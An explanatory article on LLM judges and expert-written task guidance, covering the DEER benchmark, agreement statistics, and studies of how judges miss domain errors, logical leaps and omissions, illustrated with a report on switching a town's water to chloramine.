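# Expert-written task guidance for LLM judges: how it helps them find domain errors, logical leaps and omissions, and where it fails

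## LLM judges, rubrics and task-specific guidance

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use them to measure new models, sort training data and give feedback during training, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Specialists graded 45 reports by hand for *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on writing expert-level research reports. Each report took a specialist an hour and a half on average. Automated grading cost roughly $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

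A specialist has knowledge that an LLM judge may lack. Expert guidance is meant to give the judge some of that knowledge in writing. For a given task, a specialist lists what an adequate answer must contain. Each entry, or required element, is a statement that the judge can check against the answer. DEER calls such a list Expert Evaluation Guidance.

### What a judge receives and returns

In practice a judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

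E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the answer under evaluation, C is the context that accompanies it, and the model P generates the evaluation E from the two together. Rubrics, guidance and reference answers all belong to C. They change what the model reads and leave the model itself as it was.

A judge's evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a pick from a longer list of options. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge may explain its verdict and suggest improvements to the answer. DEER's judge reads the task, the report, the guidance and a set of grading criteria, then scores the report from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with a short rationale for each score.

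In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note that comparing answers in pairs becomes laborious as the number of systems grows (ten systems make 45 pairs). They add that scoring each answer on its own can miss small differences, and that the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

A program can grade a short exam answer such as "1912" by comparing it with the correct answer, without an LLM judge. But two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, and Gu and colleagues note that these metrics do poorly on open-ended writing. Word overlap also doesn't measure meaning, since "lead levels rose" and "lead levels fell" share two of their three words but have opposite meanings. Checking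 only the final conclusion isn't enough either, because a report can reach the right conclusion by bad reasoning, and the reasoning is much of what an expert reader wants from it.

### Four aids, shown on one task

Suppose a town disinfects its tap water with chlorine, and the task is to write a report on whether it should switch to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. Towns usually make this switch because chlorine reacts with organic matter to form trihalomethanes, which regulators limit, and chloramine forms fewer of them. A judge might use any of four aids to evaluate the report.

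| Aid | What the judge would read |
|---|---|
| Broad dimensions | "Rate the report from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and clarity." |
| Fixed rubric | "Every major claim follows from evidence in the report." "The introduction states the scope." (The same items would serve for a report on tax law.) |
| Task-specific rubric or expert guidance | "The report states that chloramine, unlike chlorine, largely stays in water left to stand." "The report explains that a change of disinfectant can release lead from old pipes, and calls for tests first." "The report compares the town's present trihalomethane level with the legal limit." |
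| Reference answer | A complete report by a water engineer, which recommends the switch on condition that a year of pipe tests goes well. |

Broad dimensions such as accuracy and completeness leave the judge to decide what each requires in a given task. A rubric leaves less for the judge to decide. The term comes from educational measurement. For language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, divided into separate units, or rubric items, that a judge can verify independently. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes items with two outcomes (met or not met), items with ordered levels, and items with unordered categories. Its software sends each item to the judge in a separate request, to reduce the risk that a good impression on one point influences the verdict on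 the next.

A fixed rubric is a set of items that the judge applies unchanged to every task. DEER's has 101 items. Because the items stay the same, scores can be compared across tasks, so a system that scores badly on stating its scope in 50 unrelated tasks probably has a general weakness there. But the items can't cover knowledge that only some tasks need, such as chemistry. A task-specific rubric, written for one task only, can cover that knowledge, but its scores are harder to compare across tasks. In the *RubricRAG* (2026) experiments, judges told good responses from bad ones better with rubrics that people wrote for a single query than with coarser rubrics or no rubric.

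The third row of the table combines task-specific rubrics and expert guidance, which can have the same wording but are used differently. The items of a task-specific rubric produce the score directly. Rao and Callison-Burch worked with one such collection, ResearcherBench, for which AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for 65 questions, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 to 3. The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight. If the three statements about chloramine had weights 1, 3 and 2, a report that missed only the one on lead, which has weight 3, would score 3/6, or 0.5. Expert guidance in DEER's sense has no score of its own. The judge reads it while scoring the fixed items, so it assesses "completeness" by a water engineer's standard.

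Expert-written task guidance also doesn't fit neatly into existing classifications. Chen and colleagues distinguish task-grounded criteria, which come from the task and apply only to it, from knowledge-grounded criteria, which come from professional standards or outside sources and apply to many tasks. The item about lead pipes applies to only one task, like a task-grounded criterion, but it can't be derived from the task's wording alone.

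A reference answer is one that the judge treats as correct and compares other answers with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one particularly for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. With a long report, the judge has to work out which parts of the engineer's text any adequate report would need and which are just this engineer's choices. Otherwise, another engineer who advises against the switch for good reasons might lose marks.

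### Three kinds of fault

Suppose the report on chloramine contains this sentence: "Residents who keep fish can simply let tap water stand overnight before using it." This works for chlorine, which escapes into the air, but chloramine is toxic to fish and stays in the water far longer. The sentence contains a domain error, a false or misapplied statement that takes knowledge of the field to recognise. It is also fluent, plausible and consistent with the rest of the report. To catch the error, a judge must have learned the fact about chloramine and must also recall it when reading the sentence.

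A logical leap is a conclusion that the report states without the steps or conditions that would justify it. An example is "Chloramine forms fewer trihalomethanes, so the switch will make the town's water safer." The premise is true. An attentive layman might sense a gap, but would need to know chemistry to say how much it matters. Chloramine produces some by-products of its own, and switching from chlorine can disturb the mineral scale that keeps lead inside old pipes. Experts often skip routine steps without harm, so a judge must know which steps the field allows a writer to skip.

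The third fault is omission, where the answer leaves out necessary content. If the report never mentions lead, the judge has no suspicious sentence to examine, so it needs an independent idea of what a full treatment contains. A list of required elements supplies this, and catching omissions is the most obvious use of guidance. Guidance can also expose a domain error, but more by luck, since the specialist must have foreseen the mistake or listed the fact that it contradicts.

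Han and colleagues give two reasons why judges overlook such faults. Broad criteria let a judge focus on part of a report or on its surface, and even a judge with precise criteria may lack the expertise to apply them. They address the first problem with the fixed rubric and the second with the guidance. A judge can also make an execution error, which is a failure to apply a correct criterion that is in its prompt. For example, it might mark the item about lead as met because the word "pipes" appears somewhere in the report.

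### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. The simplest measure for rankings is pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs that two evaluators rank the same way. Suppose experts give three reports 4.5, 3.0 and 2.5, and the judge gives them 4.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Both rank the first report above the other two, but they disagree about the order of the second and third. They therefore agree on two of the three pairs, and pairwise agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. DEER uses this measure with three reports per task, so a single task can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and only the average over tasks carries much information.

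The rate at which an LLM judge agrees with human graders is hard to interpret without knowing whether ties were included. In 2023 experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of first-turn votes when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Random choice would give 50% without ties and 33% with them.

For items that a judge marks as met or not met, raw agreement can flatter. Let a judge and an expert each check 100 required elements. Both mark 70 as met, both mark 10 as not met, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. But each of them marks 80% of the elements as met, so two people who handed out those marks at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa removes this chance component:

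κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance also makes a large difference in real data. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran two judge models over the ResearcherBench criteria, the models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53.

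Four other statistics recur in this literature:

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how nearly two sets of scores lie on a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks.
- Macro F1 averages a judge's accuracy on each label ("met", "not met"), where accuracy means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the example above it is 0.69, because the judge does well on "met" (0.875) and poorly on "not met" (0.5).
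- Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of raters and for scores as well as labels.
- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between raters and noise.

All of these can describe how well judges agree with experts or how well they agree with one another, and the two are easy to confuse. Five judges that all overlook the missing lead pipes agree perfectly with one another, even though all five are wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues explain the distinction using measurement theory, in which random error makes a measurement unreliable and systematic error makes it invalid. Repeating the measurement reveals only the random error. In Zheng and colleagues' data on non-tied votes from a public website, three judge models agreed with each other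 94% to 96% of the time and with the human voters 83% to 87% of the time.

Judges can agree more with experts while agreeing less with each other. Han and colleagues tested the effect of adding broad scoring dimensions. Five judge models first gave the reports an overall score and then scored them on the dimensions. With the dimensions, average pairwise agreement with experts rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges fell from 0.46 to 0.32. Pearson's r with the experts hardly changed (0.64 to 0.67), so the size of the improvement depends on the statistic. The comparison also covers only 15 tasks.

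Agreement with people is also a limited measure of an LLM judge's quality. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often collect human judgments with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. When they do, a high correlation with those judgments proves little. The graders' expertise matters too. The "experts" in Zheng and colleagues' controlled study were 58 graders, mostly graduate students, who judged randomly assigned questions. DEER matched each report with two specialists in its subject, so agreement with them is a much better test of whether a judge can detect domain errors.

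### Early history

Lists of required content are older than language models. In 2003 Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed a way to grade systems that answered questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes her pilot, in which an assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contains or does not, and marked some as vital. The list for Reeve had six nuggets, three of them vital, and one system's response contained two of the three vital ones, a recall of 2/3. Voorhees also wanted to penalise padding, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response, so she used length as a crude substitute. The method could measure omissions far better than padding. Definition questions later became part of the main task in NIST's 2003 question answering track, according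 to the track's *Overview*.

A year later, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, criticized grading summaries against a single human-written model. Graded that way, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. Their Pyramid method collects several human summaries and weights each unit of content by the number of summaries that include it. A summary's score is its total weight divided by the highest total possible for the same number of units. For example, a summary with two units weighing 4 and 2 scores 0.75 if the best possible pair weighs 4 and 4. Rankings became stable only with at least five human summaries. The method bases importance on how many writers included a unit, whereas one person decides whether a nugget is vital or an element is required. Two decades later, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025),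 in *The Great Nugget Recall*, used a language model both to write the nuggets and to look for them. The resulting scores for whole systems tracked those of human assessors well, and did so more closely when people wrote the nuggets and the model only checked for them. Agreement on individual topics still needed improvement.

Reference-guided judging got its name from Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then put its solution in the prompt as a reference. The test was tiny and the model is long obsolete, but the reference helped even though it contained nothing GPT-4 could not produce by itself. It kept the model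 from being swayed by the answers it was grading. A judge that lacks the necessary domain knowledge, such as how chloramine behaves in old pipes, cannot write that kind of reference for itself.

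## What experts notice that unaided LLM judges miss

By 2024, LLM judges agreed fairly well with ordinary raters on general questions, but it was unclear whether they would agree as well with specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues tested this in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, and wrote 25 instructions for each field on subjects such as food allergies and anxiety. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every instruction. The specialists and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better answer in each pair and explained why.

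The judge agreed with the dietitians on 64% of the pairs and with the psychologists on 60%. When the prompt told it to act as an expert, agreement rose to 68% and 64%. These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 instructions counted once. If so, agreement rose by only one instruction per field, too little to show that the expert persona works. Specialists agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. Lay users agreed with the judge on 80% of pairs in both fields, more often than the specialists did. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences.

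The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Specialists looked for claims that were wrong, outdated or harmful. One dietitian thought an answer about diabetes should have stressed the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it made a logical leap from a couple of nonspecific symptoms to a likely diagnosis. A third specialist complained that advice for a parent never mentioned seeing a professional. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the instruction or the answers, and often didn't mention harmful advice that the specialists had flagged. GPT-4 also tended to treat "clear" as "detailed", while the specialists wanted short answers in simple words. Some psychologists worried that too much information could alarm a patient.

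### An exam graded twice

A Polish experiment found a much larger gap. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes, must write a judgment on a sample case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models do this under exam conditions. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each graded the results.

| Author of the judgment | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o |
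|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

On style and language, the committee and GPT-4o differed by only one point out of ten for the two stronger texts. Almost all of the gap in their scores came from substance. The committee found misapplied provisions, articles that do not exist, and, in GPT-4.1's text, a legal problem that was not in the case. Some faults were not legal. For example, Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided, which any attentive reader could notice.

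GPT-4o had more help than the judge in the dietetics study, since its prompt included the official grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. It still gave nearly full marks for legal provisions, so putting a reference in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. The experiment covers only three texts and one judge model, which is now old. The committee also knew that AI had written the texts and may have graded them more harshly as a result, though that could hardly explain a gap of 77 points for Bielik.

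### What specialists look for, and what they overlook

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied specialists without using an LLM judge. Scientists and engineers wrote questions about their own papers, and a system built on Mixtral, a small and now old open model, answered them from the text of those papers. The team drew up a schema of error patterns from the specialists' comments on 68 answers, then tested it with ten more specialists. The final version has 20 patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers.

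Many of the errors would look fine to an outsider. One answer expanded "BVI noise" as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", then built a coherent explanation on the wrong term. Another correctly listed the four measurements engineers had made on a set of microphones but left out the calibration settings and test conditions, without which the measurements mean little. In a third case, the model's developer noted only that an answer about equipment tests lacked detail. The specialist saw that it skipped the main test, which led to most of the later improvements.

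Specialists also overlook errors. The ten in the second group first commented freely, then worked through a list of questions based on the schema. Before seeing the list, all ten had found incorrect and incomplete answers, but only one had noticed invented citation details, because the error was in that specialist's own name. With the list, eight found such errors. A written list of what to check therefore seems to help even people who know the subject thoroughly.

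### What agreement leaves out

More recent judges can agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's judgments of AI-written research reports with those of 50 people who had graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, so every pair had five human votes. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while experts agreed with each other on 58%. It also matched the majority vote on 8 of the 10 pairs. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement rate (54% to 80%) includes 58%.

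This result is less surprising than it looks. With five votes on each of ten pairs, 58% agreement between experts means that between 72% and 78% of all votes went to the majority's choice. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore agree with individual experts at least 72% of the time, even if it noticed nothing that the experts missed. Rare insight also lowers the agreement score. If one expert in five spots a fabricated result and votes against the report, that vote counts as a disagreement with the other four.

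An LLM judge and an expert can prefer the same report for different reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that the judge noticed what the expert did. For example, an engineer might prefer one report on chloramine because it mentions lead pipes, while the judge prefers it because it is longer. They agree on that pair, but the judge has missed the omission in the other report. Even the Polish grades look respectable when measured by pairwise agreement. GPT-4o and the committee both put Bielik last and disagreed only about the order of the other two, so their agreement is 2/3.

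In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave the same AI reviewers two tests. The first paired a strong machine learning paper with a weak one, as judged by signs such as citations and review scores, and checked whether the weak paper drew more critical comments. The second measured how many planted errors the reviewers caught in other papers. On the first test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working from a single prompt, did almost as well as the best system, picking out the weaker paper in 80% of pairs against 83%. But it caught only 31% of the planted errors, while the best system caught 71.6%.

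High agreement with experts is still useful for ranking systems, and it can be stronger evidence when the experts and the judge answer narrower questions. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a judge and the majority of five experts on scientific validity, but that judge had a written rubric of what to check.

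### Tests with known errors

Researchers need texts whose faults they already know to find out which ones a model misses. They can plant errors or collect papers with documented mistakes, then count how many the model reports. In these tests they explicitly ask the model to find errors, which should be easier than an LLM judge's usual task of scoring an answer from 1 to 10. A fault that the model misses even then is unlikely to lower the score it would give as a judge.

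The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test was OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5. This open-source program reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. With a single prompt for the whole paper instead, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 14.7%. Pooling the errors OpenAIReview found when run on six different models raised the total to 83.3%.

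In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) got similar results by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60. The weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not have human reviewers read the altered papers, so the study doesn't show how many errors a careful psychologist would have found.

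These numbers measure recall, the share of known errors that a system reports, and a system can raise its recall by making more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 errors, but Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also measures recall with no penalty for false alarms, using 717 known issues in 200 mathematics preprints. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the ten other models reported between 2 and 7. When people who used OpenAIReview on real papers voted a comment down, they mostly complained of false positives and trivial points.

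### Domain errors

The cleanest test of domain errors is in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). A judge from the GPT family was given 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained a single error that physicians had labelled. It had no source document to compare the texts with, so it had to rely on its medical knowledge. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the flawed ones.

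Some of the misses seem to come from a lack of specialised knowledge. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with planted citation errors, such as a changed number or a dropped condition in the account of an earlier paper. Three LLMs, working from memory, caught 47.4% of these errors in machine learning papers but only 16.7% in astrophysics papers. Part of the gap arose because more of the machine learning errors could be caught by anyone familiar with the field (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics). With the same mix of errors in both fields, the models would still have caught 39.6% in machine learning. They may know the machine learning literature better, although the errors in that field could also have been easier in ways the classification didn't capture.

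Access to the sources helped. SKEPTHICAL, a system that finds and reads the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the astrophysics errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

Legal citations show a subtler version of the problem. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case, but did much worse when the case was right and the cited passage did not support the claim. On the hardest examples, they caught 36.5% to 60.6% of such errors in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. GPT-4o had the highest recall on the hard court examples without any special method, but it also raised more false alarms. Models often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic as the claim. A similar mistake might explain the 28 points GPT-4o gave in Poland for provisions that were real but irrelevant.

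A judge may also have the same knowledge gaps as the model it is grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, warns that a GPT-based judge can give high scores to GPT-written text containing errors that the model family fails to recognise. It also cites studies of diagnosis coding in which judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and so overstated the tested models' performance.

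### Logical leaps

Few tests isolate logical leaps. The closest category is "faulty reasoning" in Nguyen and colleagues' test. A single prompt for the whole paper caught 36.8% of these errors, and OpenAIReview's passage-by-passage reading caught 68.4%. Detection of altered mathematical symbols improved much less. Reading by passage adds no knowledge of the subject, so the models must have been able to recognise many of the leaps missed with the single prompt. They probably overlooked them because the text was long. This fits the first of Han and colleagues' two explanations for missed faults, that a judge with broad instructions attends to only part of a report.

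Real mistakes in proofs are a harder test, because nobody designed them to be found. The SPOT benchmark collects manuscripts with documented errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) examines the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT with faulty equations or proofs, which contain 29 such errors in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of them. The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but the two numbers may not be comparable, because SPOT as a whole consists largely of image problems, such as duplicated figures. Either way, models are getting better at checking proofs, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest.

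Whoever builds such a test also has to decide which gaps count as faults. The *K2-Horizon* benchmark excludes routine algebra that an author skipped, and it draws most of its issues from corrections in later versions of the same paper. Its answer key therefore already reflects a judgment about which steps a mathematician may omit.

Outside mathematics, fluent writing seems to hide weak arguments from LLM judges. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen judge compared drafts of literature reviews. The judge struggled to tell good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements when assessing whether the sources supported the claims. It also strongly preferred AI-written drafts, while the experts ranked the human ones first. The Polish grades follow the same pattern. The committee gave the three texts 7, 5 and 0 points for the logic of the argument, while GPT-4o gave them 10, 9 and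 9.

### Omissions

Models find omissions harder than anything else in these tests. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy, and he made it harder partly by deleting text instead of altering it. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one of these cases, he had removed a paper's details of preregistration (the practice of publishing a study's plan in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

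Models have trouble identifying omissions even when they can compare a text with the original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a model an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asks for the missing parts. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at spotting inserted text in this setting, but scores fell by an average of 56.9% for removed text. Removing fewer passages made the task harder. The proposed explanation is that a language model's attention mechanism works on text that is present, and a gap contains no text to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance substantially, but the text an ordinary judge evaluates has no such markers.

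Fox and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether LLM judges notice omissions. AI tools now draft notes of medical consultations, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. The researchers made flawed copies of notes they had verified, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.50. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, GPT-family judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. A Gemini model tested with two of those versions reached about 0.95 for added or altered facts and 0.55 to 0.68 for missing ones.

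In normal use, a judge sees one note and has no correct copy for comparison. On single notes, the version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Asking for a yes or no on whether the note was accurate and complete made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, but barely improved its ability to tell them apart. It flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones. These judges had to answer without a reasoning step, so judges that reason at length might do better. Fox also works for an evaluation vendor.

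People do not seem to have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as false statements, though they caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

One result in *LitReview Arena* points the other way. The Qwen judge did best on coverage, meaning whether a review included the important papers, with a correlation of 0.55 with the experts. This may be because the standard papers of a field are often cited together in a model's training data, which gives it a rough list to check the review against.

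A list also helped most with the medical notes. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. In a single prompt, this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The model could write the list itself because every fact was in the transcript, but a report on chloramine comes with no such source.

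## How experts write and cross-check the guidance

Someone who knows the field has to write the list of required content for a task like the chloramine report. Han and colleagues had specialists write both DEER's 50 tasks and the list for each one.

### From an exam question to a report task

The tasks began as questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions that experts in many subjects wrote to test language models. Each question comes with a short answer and a rationale. To choose among them, Han and colleagues sorted 5,842 queries to their company's research system by topic and sampled exam questions in similar proportions. They didn't use the queries as tasks, because most came from non-specialists and many made sense only within a longer conversation.

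They also ran a preliminary test and dropped questions that were too difficult for LLM-based evaluation. This is reasonable for building a usable benchmark, but the remaining tasks may not show how well guidance helps where LLM judges perform worst.

A specialist in the subject then read each question with its answer and rationale, identified the concepts and theories behind it, and wrote a prompt for a report about them. The specialist removed anything that would reveal the answer, including conclusions and proofs, and kept only general directions, such as the scope of the analysis and the perspectives to compare.

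To take an invented example, an examiner might ask why a switch to chloramine can raise lead levels in a town with old pipes. The report task would be to assess whether a town should change its disinfectant, taking account of health, cost and the state of the network. Only the exam question mentions the lead problem, so a report that never mentions lead has a real gap. If the prompt named everything the report had to contain, the judge could check the report against the prompt and would hardly need a specialist's guidance.

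A second specialist from the same field reviewed each prompt, in several rounds if necessary, to check that the task was not too narrow, required expert knowledge, had a concrete enough scope, and didn't hint too strongly at the answer. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because a good writer given a vague prompt may reasonably cover something that isn't on the list, but a detailed prompt reveals the content that the list is supposed to test.

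### Drafting and reviewing the list

The specialist who wrote the prompt also drafted the guidance by asking what an adequate expert report would have to cover. Some required elements came from the prompt and its writing directions, and others from the concepts behind the original exam question. The specialist left out anything optional.

A second specialist from the same field then made three checks:

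- The list covers the topic's mandatory content in enough detail, and a judge can evaluate each element.
- The list doesn't turn optional content or stylistic preferences into requirements.
- The list leaves out nothing that the prompt's writing directions ask for.

The check on detail guards against elements like "discusses water quality", which almost any report on the subject would meet. The check on optional content keeps writers from being penalized for treating the subject differently from the specialist, a problem that reference answers also have. The comparison with the prompt keeps the list aligned with the task, since a specialist concentrating on hidden requirements could easily forget the stated ones. Han and colleagues add that reviewers looked for omissions, redundancies and ambiguities.

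None of these checks tests whether the elements are true. A reviewer who knows the field would presumably correct an obvious mistake, but reviewers have no instruction to look for one. A false element can lower a correct report's score, because DEER's judge prompt gives the guidance "absolute priority". If a report doesn't meet the guidance for a rubric item, the judge can't give it more than 6 out of 10 on that item, whatever its other strengths.

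The writers and reviewers had a master's degree in the relevant field or equivalent expertise. That is enough to know a subject's standard results, but they may not have done research on the particular topic.

Han and colleagues don't report how many elements the reviewers added, removed or rewrote, or how often the two specialists disagreed. These figures would help readers judge both the drafts and the review. If reviewers rewrote a third of the elements, a single specialist's draft is unreliable and another reviewer would probably find more to correct. If they changed almost nothing, either the drafts were good or the reviewers mostly deferred to them.

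### Other ways to check a list

Three other benchmarks use task-specific rubrics instead of guidance, but their writers face the same problem as DEER's. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 1,147 pairs of answers, with a human-written rubric for each pair. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 101 research prompts with 2,593 rubric items. *DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on what the company's users asked for.

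| Benchmark | First draft | Later checks | Negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER (Han and colleagues) | One specialist | A second specialist reviews the draft | No |
| RubricBench (Zhang and colleagues) | Two annotators, working independently | A senior reviewer merges the drafts; a final pass removes contradictions and overlaps; spot checks on model answers | No |
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | One expert, with no model-written items | A second expert revises it with the first; a third reviews the result independently | Yes, down to −5 |
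| *DRACO* | One specialist, with help from a language model | A second specialist proposes revisions; a research system attempts the task; two more experts review the rubric | Yes, down to −500 |

DEER's reviewer starts from a finished list, which makes missing items harder to notice than flaws in the items already there. LLM judges have much the same difficulty with omissions. Comparing two independent drafts makes gaps visible. If one water engineer lists lead pipes and the other doesn't, the senior reviewer can ask about the difference.

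RubricBench's senior reviewer, however, keeps only criteria that have consensus and removes those that seem subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This keeps one annotator's personal preferences out of the rubric, but it can also remove a point that only one annotator knew about. In a specialised field, such points are a large part of why one asks an expert. The risk is probably smaller in RubricBench, where over a third of the pairs are general chat and most rubrics have only four to six items. Its nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields.

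Zhang and colleagues also hid the candidate answers from the rubric writers. Someone who has read two reports and liked one may write criteria that justify that preference, perhaps without noticing. Writers who see only the instruction can't do this, though they still have to infer its unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. But these writers also can't learn from the mistakes in actual answers.

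Negative items can catch domain errors that a list of required content would reveal only by chance. Sharma and colleagues let experts write negatively weighted items for likely errors. An answer's score is the total weight of the items that apply to it, divided by the total of the positive weights. An item that applies only partly counts half. Suppose a rubric for the chloramine report has positive items with weights 5, 4 and 3, and an item with weight −4 for advising fish keepers to let tap water stand overnight. A report that meets every positive item but gives this advice scores (12 − 4)/12, or 0.67, instead of the 1 it would get without the negative item.

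The expert still has to foresee the error, and experts seem to do this rarely. In *DRACO*, 415 of the 3,934 items are negative, or about four per task. Only 0.4 per task concern factual accuracy, and the most common kind penalises poor presentation. However, the penalties for harmful medical content run from −50 to −500, while no positive item is worth more than 20.

"Expert-written" can also mean different things. *DRACO* recruited 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. Their experts worked only on subjects they knew, but weren't specialists in each prompt's field. They can recognise a vague or unfair item, but may not know that a new disinfectant can release lead. A benchmark limited to one field can more easily draw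 its writers from a single profession. Zhang and colleagues mention HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written rubrics, as an example.

The benchmarks differ on whether a language model should help with the first draft. DRACO's specialists exchanged at least six messages with a model for each rubric. Sharma and colleagues allowed no model-written items, because a person who only reviews a model's list may stay too close to it. The same argument applies to DEER's reviewers, who read a colleague's list before writing anything themselves.

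Unlike Han and colleagues' paper, *DRACO* reports how often later checks sent work back. After the second specialist had accepted a rubric, the team ran Perplexity's own research system on the task. If the system scored above 90%, they concluded that the task was too easy or the rubric too lenient, and returned the task to the first specialist. About 45% of tasks went back at this stage, and about 10% of rubrics went back at the final review.

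The 45% figure measures how many tasks were too easy for that system, not how many rubrics contained mistakes. Tasks with bad rubrics may even be more likely to pass the test, because a false item lowers the score of a correct answer and makes the task look harder. The 10% figure is better evidence about rubric quality, since it implies that two specialists can agree on a rubric that later reviewers find unacceptable. The developers don't say what was wrong with those rubrics.

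### A worked example: value iteration

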